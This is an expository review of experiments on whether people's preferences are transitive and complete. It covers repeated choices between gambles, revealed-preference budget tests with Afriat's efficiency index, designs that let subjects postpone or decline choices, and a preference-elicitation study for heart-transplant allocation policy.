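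With five gambles there are 20 distinct triangle inequalities, and a set of choice probabilities satisfies all of them exactly when some mixture of strict rankings could have produced it. Tversky's first subject violates six. For gambles a, c and e, for example, the observed proportions give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. However, the subject made only 20 choices per pair, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that a person whose true probabilities satisfied every inequality could produce violations this large by chance about a third of the time. Six of the eight subjects violate at least one inequality, but only one does so by a statistically significant margin, even though Tversky had selected all eight for their apparent intransitivity.

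Tversky's evidence was weaker than it looked, even by his own criterion. His test used the usual chi-square distribution, which doesn't apply when the hypothesis consists of inequalities and the best-fitting probabilities lie on the edge of what it allows. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne redid the test in 1985 with the right distribution, and only one violation of weak stochastic transitivity remained significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but the models it compared did not include mixtures of rankings.

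They also repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, this time without screening them. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of five gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with payoffs raised to between $22.40 and $28.00 to allow for inflation. The gambles in the second set all had an expected value of $8.80, which should have made them harder to choose between. The third set offered prizes such as sandwiches, paperbacks and film rentals.

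Two of the 54 sets of results, both from the same student, violated the triangle inequalities by a statistically significant margin. At the 5 percent level, chance alone would be expected to produce two or three such violations even if everyone's rankings were transitive. The test was also fairly powerful. When the researchers simulated data from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that violate the inequalities, it detected the violation 77 percent of the time.

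### Birnbaum's objection

That figure for power applies only to people whose choice probabilities violate the inequalities. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, points out that someone whose preferences are always intransitive can satisfy them. Suppose the manager compares all three pairs of drafts in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 she makes the opposite three choices, so her choices form a cycle in every round. She chooses A over B in 0.66 of the rounds, B over C in 0.66 and A over C in 0.34. Since 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is below the limit of 1, she satisfies the inequalities. Her proportions are almost the same as those of the manager whose criterion changes, whose preferences are never cyclic.

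To test whether a person's choices are transitive, one has to look at which combination of choices the person makes in each round. This is no longer possible for Tversky's experiment, because only the choice proportions survive.

Birnbaum prefers a *true-and-error model*. It assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a round, which may or may not be transitive, and sometimes fails to express them because she misreads, misremembers or presses the wrong button. To estimate how often, the experimenter presents each pair twice per round. If p is the probability that she truly prefers x to y, and e is her error rate for that pair, then

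- she chooses x both times with probability p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²,
- she changes her answer with probability 2e(1 − e).

The second expression doesn't contain p, so we can calculate the error rate from how often she reverses herself, whatever she prefers. If she reverses herself 18 percent of the time, then e = 0.1, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. We should then expect 10 percent of her choices on that pair to be wrong, even if one option is plainly better. The mixture model has no errors, so it would have to count a choice of the plainly worse option as a real preference.

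Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had already used this method on versions of Tversky's gambles with prizes a hundred times larger. They estimated that only about 1 percent of participants were truly intransitive on the three gambles they analysed. Of the 183 most reliable participants, 77 percent showed the same transitive ranking and another 9 percent its reverse.

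They also doubt that people follow the employer's rule. A person using it should ignore any feature that two gambles share, so if both offer the same chance of the larger sum, changing that chance should not change the choice. But when the chance was 5 percent in both, 95 percent of participants preferred a gamble between $4.25 and $3.25 to one between $7.25 and $1.25. When it was 95 percent in both, only 7 percent did. Birnbaum suspects that any real cycles in Tversky's data arose because two nearly equal discs can look identical.

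The dispute then turned to whether a person's repeated choices are independent of each other, as the test used by Regenwetter and colleagues requires. In the 2007 data, 72 of the 327 participants took the riskier of the two extreme gambles the first time and 59 the second time. If the two answers were independent across participants, about 13 people would have taken it both times, but 43 did. This is to be expected because some people like risk more than others, so it doesn't show whether one person's answers are independent.

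Birnbaum compared the 20 repetitions completed by each of the 18 Illinois students. For 15 students, repetitions were less alike the further apart they were, which suggests that their preferences drifted during the session. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answer that the tests of independence he later developed have unknown false-alarm rates and that their results do not replicate within participants.

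The two sides nevertheless agree about the main result on Tversky's gambles. Birnbaum calls the evidence against transitivity "underwhelming", but singles out one Illinois student who passed the triangle test. On the updated versions of gambles a to d, this student chose the higher payoff in each neighbouring pair at least 80 percent of the time, but chose a over d only 20 percent of the time, which is the kind of cycle Tversky predicted. The full cycle appeared in 12 of the student's 20 repetitions. With 18 students and several sets of gambles, one such case may be due to chance.

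### Newer tests of repeated choice

Other gambles may produce more cycles than Tversky's. Consider three lotteries that each pay one of three sums with equal probability: the first pays $2, $4 or $9, the second $1, $6 or $8, and the third $3, $5 or $7. All have an average of $5. But if each lottery is drawn separately, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five cases out of nine. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay the larger sum will therefore choose in a cycle. A paradox of this kind motivated *Predictably Intransitive Preferences* (Pogrebna and Butler, 2018). Birnbaum reanalysed the data in 2020 with the true-and-error model, and according to Pogrebna and Butler, his results generally supported the evidence for cycles.

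Another approach also uses the time people take to answer. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better to them. Suppose the manager chooses A over B 60 percent of the time, but takes A slowly and B almost at once. She may slightly prefer A on most days and strongly prefer B on the rest, so that B has the higher average utility even though she usually chooses A. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives a condition that rules this out without assuming anything about the shape of the noise. Roughly, for every time limit, she must have chosen A within it at least as often as B.

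Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, extend the method to preferences that may be cyclic. In two datasets, they find that a substantial proportion of transitivity violations reflect nontransitive preferences and cannot be explained by any model of transitive preferences with noisy choices.

This conflicts less directly with the 1 percent estimate than it seems to, because this figure is a share of violations and the estimate is a share of people. Even if most violations are genuine, violations may be rare. The method also assumes that faster answers indicate stronger preferences, so its results could be wrong for a person who answers some questions quickly out of habit.

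### Purchases from budgets

The second design has people divide a budget instead of choosing between two options. Suppose the manager has $100 a week for freelance help with her reports and divides it between fact-checking and copy-editing, whose hourly rates change.

| | Fact-checking rate | Copy-editing rate | She buys | Cost that week | Cost at the other week's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
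| Week 1 | $10 | $20 | 3 hours and 3.5 hours | $100 | $95 |
| Week 2 | $20 | $10 | 4 hours and 2 hours | $100 | $80 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 combination and had $20 left over. If she always prefers more hours of either kind of help, her choice reveals a strict preference for the week 1 combination. But in week 2 she could have bought the week 1 combination with $5 left over, which reveals the opposite preference. No utility function that increases with both kinds of help is consistent with both purchases.

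The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* rules out such conflicts, even across a chain of purchases. One purchase is directly revealed preferred to another if the buyer could have afforded the second when she made the first, and strictly so if the second would have cost less. The axiom forbids any cycle of these preferences in which at least one is strict. A weaker version, the *weak axiom*, forbids only cycles of two purchases, like the manager's.

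In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that this is all one needs to check. A finite set of purchases from budgets satisfies the generalized axiom if and only if some continuous and increasing utility function could have produced them all. The proof looks for a utility number uᵢ for each purchase i and a positive number λᵢ, which represents the utility of an extra dollar in that situation. For every two purchases i and j, these must satisfy

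uᵢ − uⱼ ≤ λⱼ × (cost of purchase i at the prices of j − amount spent on j)

For the manager, this means u₁ − u₂ ≤ −5λ₂ and u₂ − u₁ ≤ −20λ₁. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −5λ₂ − 20λ₁, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

If she had instead bought 2 hours of fact-checking and 6 of copy-editing in week 2, that purchase would have cost $140 in week 1. The second condition would then be u₂ − u₁ ≤ 40λ₁, and u₁ = 0, u₂ = 5 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 would satisfy both conditions. These numbers give a utility function, the smaller of 10f + 20c − 100 and 20f + 10c − 95, where f and c are the hours of fact-checking and copy-editing. In week 1 she can't spend more than $100, so the first expression, and therefore her utility, can't exceed 0, and her purchase reaches this maximum. In week 2 the second expression limits her utility to 5, which her purchase also reaches.

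### How much a buyer wastes

Almost everyone makes some mistakes over dozens of purchases, so a pass-or-fail test is not very informative. Afriat also proposed an *efficiency index*, which is the largest fraction of every budget that one can keep while removing all the conflicts. With the manager's original purchases, the budgets have to shrink by just over 5 percent before she can no longer afford the week 1 combination in week 2. This removes the conflict, so her index is 0.95. One can read this as her wasting up to 5 percent of her money. The index depends on the smallest budget cut that breaks the cycle, so the $20 she left unused in week 1 doesn't lower it further.

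At these prices, the lowest possible index is 0.5, which belongs to a buyer who spends the whole budget on the more expensive service each week. An index of 0.95 is therefore less impressive than it would be if the scale started at 0. Scores are easier to interpret as comparisons between people who face similar budgets than as grades out of 1.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applies the index to 154 people who each made 50 choices in a laboratory. For each choice, the participant divided a budget between three accounts with different prices, knowing that only one would pay out. One account had a known one-third chance of paying out. The chances of the other two were unknown but added up to two thirds. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) reports a version in which 168 students from two Californian universities knew that all three chances were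 one third.

Only 20 of the 154 participants, or 13 percent, were perfectly consistent with some utility function. With known chances it was 27 of the 168, or 16 percent. But most of the others came close:

| Share of participants | Waste at most, unknown chances | Waste at most, known chances |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.9% of the budget | 0.4% |
| 50 percent | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| 75 percent | 7.6% | 8.7% |
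| 90 percent | 13.6% | 17.2% |
| 95 percent | 16.3% | 21.3% |

The two columns differ by no more than chance would allow, so not knowing the odds doesn't seem to make people less consistent.

Choices that fit a utility function can still be poor ones. Suppose two accounts have equal chances of paying out, a token costs $1 in the first and $2 in the second, and someone buys one token in the first and two in the second for $5. She could have bought two in the first and one in the second for $4, with the same chances of each payoff. Some increasing utility function fits her choice, but it must rank one account above the other for no apparent reason. When participants knew the chances, 63 percent had an index above 0.95. This fell to 28 percent when Dembo and colleagues allowed only utility functions consistent with the equal chances.

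*Who Is (More) Rational?*, published in 2014 by Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman, is the largest well-known study of this kind. Instead of students, it tested more than 1,000 adults from a representative panel of Dutch households, who each made 25 choices between two accounts. Their index averaged about 0.88, so the typical participant wasted considerably more than the students did, even with half as many choices and so fewer chances to be inconsistent. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, and the association remained when the researchers controlled for other characteristics. This suggests that the index captures something about how people handle money outside the experiment, though wealth might also improve their choices, or something unmeasured might affect both.

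### Cycles of two and cycles of three

The Californian experiments included a third account to allow for violations of the generalized axiom in which no two purchases conflict. With only two goods, as in the Dutch study, every set of purchases that violates the axiom includes two that conflict with each other. With three goods, a person's purchases can form a longer cycle without any two of them conflicting, which could happen if the person's preferences were complete but intransitive.

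In both experiments, every participant who violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference also violated the weak one. For all but four people in each experiment, the index needed to remove the pairwise conflicts was also enough to remove all the others. Dembo and colleagues conclude that regret theory and Fishburn's functions of pairs can't explain the data, because these theories permit long cycles but not pairwise conflicts.

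They go further and take the pairwise conflicts as a sign of incomplete preferences. But complete preferences rule out these conflicts only if a person always buys what she likes best and her preferences stay the same. Someone with complete preferences can still contradict herself if she clicks the wrong option or her taste for risk changes over 50 rounds. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations from incompleteness, though it does show that intransitivity alone is not enough to account for people's inconsistencies.

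### Why passing does not establish completeness

Afriat's theorem implies that some complete and transitive ranking fits the purchases of the 20 perfectly consistent participants. It doesn't show that they had such a ranking when they chose, so their preferences may have been incomplete.

Suppose the manager is sure only that more hours of either service are better, and has no idea how to trade fact-checking against copy-editing. On any budget, she then can't rank the combinations that use up the money, but she still has to pick one. If she always spends half the budget on each service, her purchases maximise the product f × c, and her index is exactly 1 however many budgets she faces. In week 1 she buys 5 hours of fact-checking and 2.5 of copy-editing. The product is 12.5, against 10.5 for 3 hours of fact-checking and 3.5 of copy-editing, so the fitted function implies that she prefers the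 first combination, even though she may say that she can't compare them.

Without the habit, the same manager might have bought 3 and 3.5 hours in week 1 and 4 and 2 hours in week 2, as in the original example. Each purchase is undominated in its own week, but together they give her an index of 0.95. So people with identical incomplete preferences can pass or fail depending on how they settle the choices their preferences leave open. Dembo and colleagues note that a person with incomplete preferences can have well-defined demands, meaning that on each budget she can buy something without passing up anything she prefers.

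Repeated choices between pairs have the same limitation. Tversky's subjects and the Illinois students had to pick a gamble every time. Regenwetter and colleagues observe that this format makes every recorded answer look complete, whatever the person thinks, and recommend letting people say that they have no strict preference.

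## Experiments on whether people can compare every pair of options

Experiments can let people decline to answer instead of forcing a choice, but a skipped question is also hard to interpret. If the manager skips the comparison of drafts A and B, she may be unable to rank them, consider them equally good, or be tired of comparing drafts.

Forcing her to answer only hides the ambiguity. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that forced comparisons give the same weight to a firm judgment as to the pick of someone who is torn or indifferent. A single pick also doesn't show which other drafts she would have accepted. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, propose tests for analysts who see only some of the choices a person would make from a menu.

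Experimenters therefore attach consequences to not choosing, so that fewer motives can explain it. Suppose the manager must pay 50 pence to postpone her choice. If she is indifferent, she should pick either draft and keep the money, so paying suggests that she is not. It doesn't show that she can't rank the drafts, because she may just want to put off the effort. Each design leaves some other explanation open:

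| Alternative to choosing one option | Consequence | Motives other than incomparability |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "I don't know" | The answer doesn't affect her pay | Saving effort |
| Postpone the choice | She loses a small sum | Saving effort, hoping to learn more |
| Let a random device choose | She gets either option | Indifference, a liking for randomness |
| Choose several options | She gets one of them | Indifference, a bonus for choosing more |

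### Letting people say "I don't know"

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people decline to compare two options without penalty, but gave them a reason to answer when they could. They recruited 639 Americans online to compare gambles on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. For each of 50 pairs, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them.

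The researchers used each subject's answers to estimate her preferences, then based any bonus on what the estimate implied she would want in a choice she never faced, rather than paying out the gambles she ranked higher. They left "I don't know" answers out of the estimate. Guessing could therefore make the estimate less accurate, and skipping a question she could answer withheld useful information. The incentive to answer carefully was probably weak, since one answer in 50 has little effect on the estimate and only one subject in ten received a bonus.

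Thirty-nine percent of the subjects said "I don't know" at least once. Those who did gave that answer in an average of 3.3 of the 50 comparisons, and it made up only about 3 percent of all responses. Subjects seem to have distinguished it from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93 percent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 percent said they didn't know. Subjects tended to report indifference when the gambles were similar and to say they didn't know when the gambles were very different.

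A person may be unable to rank two gambles because she is unsure how likely an outcome is or how much risk she wants to take. Nielsen and Rigotti found that uncertainty about how much risk to take matters more. Among subjects who were unsure of the probability, 43 percent said "I don't know" at least once, but so did 36 percent of those who were sure. When the researchers told new subjects that the probability was one third or one half, 37 percent still said "I don't know" at least once.

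It rose to 76 percent among 200 further subjects who faced gambles with hidden payoffs, some of them written as long sums. This shows that people will use the answer when they need it. The result is weaker evidence that complex options make preferences incomplete, because someone who can't tell what a gamble pays may have no trouble ranking it once they know.

### What changed answers reveal

Nielsen and Rigotti's higher figure, 98 percent, also counts subjects who showed only indirect signs of incomplete preferences. All subjects also compared the same gambles without the option to state indifference or say "I don't know". In 14 percent of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. The researchers suggest that such reversals reveal incompleteness that subjects are unaware of. Of all subjects, 95 percent reversed at least one preference, and only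 2 percent neither reversed a preference nor said "I don't know".

The 98 percent is less informative than it looks, because a single reversal is enough for a subject to count. A typical subject stated about 45 strict preferences. If she had a complete ranking but reversed each answer with a probability of 14 percent, her chance of making no reversals would be 0.86⁴⁵, or about one in a thousand. Birnbaum's true-and-error model gives the probability of a reversal as 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so mistakes in only 7.5 percent of answers would produce that reversal rate. Subjects may well have made mistakes that often, since they said they preferred a gamble that paid more whatever the word turned out to be only 89 percent of the time.

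A better argument for the indirect measure is that people tended to reverse themselves on the same pairs for which others said "I don't know", with a correlation of about 0.8 across pairs. Equal carelessness on every pair would not produce this pattern. But people also make more mistakes when two gambles seem almost equally good, and some may say "I don't know" about such a pair. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't distinguish incompleteness from noisy choice here. The 39 percent who reported incompleteness are therefore much firmer evidence than the 98 percent.

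Forced choice also produced more intransitivity. Transitivity failed in 4.0 percent of forced choices. When subjects could decline to choose, it failed in 1.7 percent of their strict preferences, or 3.3 percent counting violations that involve indifference. Of the violations under forced choice, 29 percent involved a pair that the subject had elsewhere called equal or said she couldn't rank. But 22 percent of the transitive comparisons also involved such a pair, so these pairs explain only a small part of the intransitivity.

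### An urn with unknown contents

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for a pattern of choices that standard models of complete preferences can't explain. Subjects chose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour came out. They knew the contents of urn A, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over 21 decisions. Urn B stayed the same throughout, and a colleague with no other part in the experiment had filled it in secret. Subjects could also say they were indifferent, and a fair random device then picked the urn.

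Suppose a subject treats urn B as a 50 percent chance of winning. She prefers urn A when it offers more than 50 percent and urn B when it offers less, so she can be indifferent in only one decision. The same is true if she is pessimistic and treats urn B as a 40 percent chance.

Someone with *Bewley preferences*, named after the economist Truman Bewley, instead considers a range of probabilities and prefers one option to another only if it is better across the whole range. This is like a multi-utility model, but with several probabilities instead of several utility functions. If her range for urn B is 40 to 60 percent, she can't rank the urns when urn A offers 45, 50 or 55 percent, so she may use the random device three times.

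About half the subjects used it more than once. Hardly anyone did when other subjects chose between a gamble with known odds and a safe payment, so mistakes and an inability to notice small differences probably don't explain the behavior. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), the published version, also rules out that subjects treated different probabilities as the same.

Some people may like leaving a decision to chance. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up in which Cettolin and Riedl charged a small amount to use the random device. Of the subjects who had used it repeatedly, half never paid and about a third always did. A subject who can't rank the urns has no obvious reason to pay for a random draw, so those who always paid probably wanted the randomness itself. If these proportions also hold for the first experiment,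 incomplete preferences best explain the choices of about a quarter of all its subjects.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, address the same ambiguity with a mechanism that identifies the choices consistent with broad classes of complete preferences. They find that choices violating subjective expected utility often don't fit more flexible models of complete preferences either. They attribute deliberate randomization to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

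The experiments give conflicting results when the odds are known. Cettolin and Riedl found almost no repeated use of the random device, while Nielsen and Rigotti found as much incompleteness as when the odds were unknown. One possible reason is that choosing between a gamble and a safe payment is easier than choosing between two gambles. But in a 2015 study by Robin Cubitt and colleagues, 87 percent of subjects said at some point that they were unsure whether they preferred a gamble or a certain sum. Saying so did not affect their pay, which depended only on a best estimate that they also had to give. When Cohen, Jaffray and Said offered an "I do not know" answer in the 1980s and then chose on the subject's behalf, only about 10 percent of subjects showed indecision. The measured rate of incompleteness evidently depends a good deal on the consequences of admitting indecision.

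### Paying to postpone a choice

In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested that people often make intransitive choices when they force themselves to choose between incomparable options. If so, people who are free to postpone such choices should contradict themselves less. Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this with five headsets of similar price but different features. Subjects at the University of St Andrews saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

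One subject in four won a headset from a randomly drawn menu, along with some cash. Winners who had postponed choosing from that menu lost £1 of the cash in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second. Switching to a different headset at the end cost more, £4 or £6, so subjects had a reason to postpone a choice they were likely to regret. About 35 percent of those who could postpone did so at least once, and on average they postponed at nearly half of the menus.

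| Share with no contradictory choices | Had to choose | Could postpone |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 57% | 71% |
| Simulated subjects choosing at random | 0% | 10% |
| Least indecisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

The first row supports Luce and Raiffa, but someone who postpones many choices has fewer chances to contradict herself. The researchers corrected for this by simulating subjects who chose at random from the same menus as the real ones. Subtracting the second row from the first reduces the gap between the groups from 14 percentage points to 4.

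The last two rows, which separate decisive from indecisive people using a personality questionnaire with statements such as "I find it easy to make decisions", are more persuasive. Being able to postpone made almost no difference to decisive people but a large one to indecisive people. This is what one would expect if forced choice causes contradictions by making people rank options they can't compare. However, part of the difference may be because indecisive people postpone more often and so make fewer choices. In a further experiment with money lotteries, the researchers found no significant overall difference between the groups.

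The experiment also shows that postponing needn't mean that options are incomparable. The first round included menus with only one headset, where postponing could cost money but there was nothing to compare. On at least one of these menus, 58 subjects postponed. The researchers excluded these subjects, which left 86 in the group that could postpone, but report that the main results hold when the excluded subjects are included.

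For the remaining subjects who postponed, the researchers tested a model in which a person chooses only if one option is at least as good as all the others. It explained the behaviour of 81 percent of them better than utility maximization did, but this is an easy test to pass, because a utility maximizer never postpones. It fitted the behaviour of 30 percent perfectly.

Incompleteness does not fully explain inconsistent choices either, since 29 percent of the subjects who could postpone choosing still contradicted themselves. Their preferences might be both incomplete and cyclic. Dembo and colleagues note that models of such preferences exist but that nobody has yet tested one against data.

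### Choosing more than one option

Letting subjects choose several options from a menu reveals indifference more directly. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, had 138 subjects choose one or more pairs of gift cards from each of 50 menus. A subject who chose every pair on a menu got one of them at random. A subject who chose only some could later pick freely among those, but lost money if she switched to a pair she had not chosen. This gave subjects a reason to choose all their favourite pairs and no others.

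The choices of 100 subjects, or 72 percent, came close to maximizing a utility function, by a generous standard that allows up to 15 of the 50 choices to deviate. Of these subjects, 83 percent were indifferent between at least two different pairs of cards, with an average of more than three such ties. A test that assumed strict preferences would have mistaken some of these ties for errors. But a subject who can't rank two pairs may also choose both. The data deposit for a later version of the study, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), describes a method that treats indecisiveness as a third component, besides strict preference and indifference.

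In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) used a similar design to test whether allowing for incomplete preferences explains more of people's choices. Subjects in Paris chose among four paid tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, memorising letters and copying letters. They could choose several tasks from each menu, and a random draw determined which one they performed. They made all their choices once without a bonus and once with a bonus of up to one cent for choosing more tasks.

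In this design, the manager would reveal incomplete preferences by choosing both drafts when offered A and B, and both when offered B and A+, the corrected version of A, but only A+ when offered A and A+. No single utility function fits these choices, but a model with incomplete preferences does, provided that she chooses every undominated draft.

| Model | Subjects it fits, no bonus | Subjects it fits, one-cent bonus |
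|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive preferences | 44% | 40% |
| Incomplete preferences with transitive strict preference | 45% | 42% |
| Complete preferences, but the other options on the menu affect how precisely she chooses | 88% | 96% |

Allowing incompleteness therefore accounts for only a handful of the 180 subjects. The last model does far better, partly because it is much more flexible. It lets a subject choose a slightly worse task along with the best one, and how much worse that task can be may vary with the menu and the tasks.

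These results are weaker evidence against incompleteness than they seem. The design can't separate incompleteness from intransitive indifference, so the second model covers both, and it assumes that an undecided person chooses every undominated task. Someone who can't rank adding against copying might choose one of them arbitrarily. Still, many violations of utility theory don't have the pattern of the corrected typo, and so need another explanation. Indifference was also sensitive to money. Among subjects whose choices fitted a utility function, the average number of ties among the six pairs of tasks rose from 1.65 to 2.89 when Bouacida added the one-cent bonus.

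### Whether the difficulty passes

In 1997, Amartya Sen distinguished *tentative* incompleteness, which may disappear with more thought or information, from *assertive* incompleteness, the claim that the options can't be ranked at all. An experimenter can begin to separate the two by asking people the same questions repeatedly.

In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) gave 308 subjects in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, with no feedback between rounds. Subjects could postpone any choice, at a cost of 50 pence or 50 cents if that decision later determined their pay.

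| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a utility function without ties | 34% | 57.5% |
| Fit expected utility without ties | 24% | 40% |
| Violate transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Postpone at least once | 16% | 15% |
| Average time per decision | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

Many subjects became consistent just by facing the choices again. They may have discovered what they preferred or settled on a rule, like the manager's rule of always splitting her budget in half. Nielsen and Rigotti suspect that people complete their preferences with such rules. Consistency in the last round therefore doesn't show that a subject already had a ranking in the first round.

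Dohmen and Gerasimou also showed subjects the pairs on which their first and last choices differed, without saying which choice came when, and asked which lottery they now preferred. Subjects chose the later choice 71 percent of the time, the earlier one 25.5 percent, and "I don't know" 3.5 percent. This counts against treating every reversal as a sign of lasting incompleteness, because subjects who changed their minds could usually say which lottery they now preferred.

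Some reversals may also reflect indifference. If alternating between two lotteries counts as finding them equally good, the choices of 26 percent of subjects fit a single utility function over all 75 decisions, and more than half of these subjects had at least one tie. But Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that interpreting every inconsistency as indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive".

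Unlike the contradictions, the refusals to choose barely declined. Subjects postponed 98 choices in the first round and 97 in the last, which Dohmen and Gerasimou take as support for assertive incompleteness. The headset experiments also suggest it. Subjects postponed about as often whether or not they could try out the headsets before their final choice, so most were probably not waiting for information.

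However, only a few people refused persistently. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, 82 subjects postponed at some point, but only 22, or 7 percent of the sample, postponed at the same menu all five times. Twenty of the 22 did so at one menu, which accounted for 192 of the 486 postponed choices. One of the lotteries on that menu gave a 15 percent chance of 10 pounds or euros and a 22.5 percent chance of 20. The other gave a 20 percent chance of 9 and a 17.5 percent chance of 24.

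Another menu offered the same prizes with all of these chances doubled, and subjects postponed only 59 times. By the independence axiom, anyone who can rank one pair of lotteries should rank the other the same way. If subjects had refused only because they couldn't weigh a larger prize against a better chance of winning, the two menus should have been about equally hard. The awkward percentages and lower stakes probably explain much of the difference, so even some of the most persistent refusals may come from a reluctance to do the arithmetic.

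## Surveys and elicitation studies of real stakeholders

Surveys about public policy or people's own lives ask for comparisons such as survival against fairness or income against health. These are harder than choices between gambles, gift cards or headsets, which are easy to describe and matter little to the people choosing. Some researchers assume that a utility function lies behind the survey answers and estimate it. Others let people decline to answer, or ask them the same question again a few days later.

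### Estimating weights for a heart-transplant policy

Donor hearts are scarce, so any rule for allocating them has to trade some goals against others. Researchers usually ask people which of two patients should receive an organ. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked them to compare the overall results of two policies instead. Their reasoning is that stakeholders should say what the system ought to achieve, and a computer can then work out which rule achieves it. One question looked like this:

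| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | +0.04 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% | +0.28 |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% | −0.03 |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor areas | 62.6% | 57.2% | −0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | +0.01 |
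| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles | +0.05 |

The last column divides each difference by the range of that outcome in the study, for example 5 to 22 life years or 50 to 100 percent survival. Participants could choose A, B or "too close to call".

The study assumes that each participant has a linear utility, a weighted sum of a policy's scores from 0 to 1 on the six outcomes. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Zilberstein and colleagues chose this form partly because less restricted utilities could require exponentially many questions.

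Each answer rules out some weights. Suppose a participant cares only about survival, with weight s, and patients from poor areas, with weight 1 − s. If she chooses B, then 0.28s must be greater than 0.09(1 − s), so s must be above 0.24. The next question should split the remaining range, so it might offer a gain of 0.15 in survival for a loss of 0.25 in the transplant rate for poor areas. The gain and loss balance at s = 0.625, so s is above 0.625 if she accepts the trade and below it if she refuses. If she says "too close to call", the study assumes that the two policies differ in utility by at most 0.01, which leaves only values of s between 0.60 and 0.65.

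The possible values of the six weights form a five-dimensional set, and each answer makes a flat cut through it. The program finds a central point of the remaining set and picks two policies that are equally good at that point but differ in the direction where the weights are least certain. If 30 questions don't narrow the set enough, the program switches to a slower method that is guaranteed to finish, provided the utility is linear and the answers are accurate.

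A participant may also say "too close to call" because she can't compare survival with fairness at all. The program then treats her as if she had weighed them and found a near tie. In the example, this answer fixes her weights more precisely than any other.

### How well the weights predicted new answers

The 26 participants each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 40. Each then answered ten more about randomly chosen policies, and the researchers used those answers to test the fitted weights.

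| Margin allowed | Agreement on all answers | Agreement excluding "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

With a margin of 0.1, the fitted utility counts as correct unless it rates the rejected policy more than 0.1 above the chosen one. This margin is generous, since 0.1 is worth about 4.6 life years per donor heart at the participants' average weights. The 80 percent figure better reflects how often the weights predict a choice, while the 93.6 percent figure shows that large errors are rare.

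The errors might arise because people's preferences aren't linear. Someone might insist on a minimum survival rate, for instance. She could easily put this into words, but no set of weights can express it. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing, so Zilberstein and colleagues gave their answers and explanations to three language models and asked the models to predict the answers to 130 test questions. They were right 65 to 73 percent of the time, and 72 to 79 percent when they also received the fitted weights. The linear utility alone was right 82 percent of the time, which is four more answers than the best language model. The comparison gives no reason to abandon linearity, but it is too small to establish that preferences are linear.

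The participants differed a good deal in what they cared about:

| Outcome | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Patients from poor areas | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The weight participants gave to hard-to-match patients has a standard deviation larger than its average, so a few participants must have given these patients a lot of weight and most very little.

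### From the weights to a policy

The researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise the average weights, using American transplant data from January to March 2019, and tested it in a simulation of the following nine months. As a benchmark they used the best possible allocation with perfect foresight of which donors and patients would arrive. The current US policy achieved 0.66 of the benchmark's utility, and the new policy achieved 0.95.

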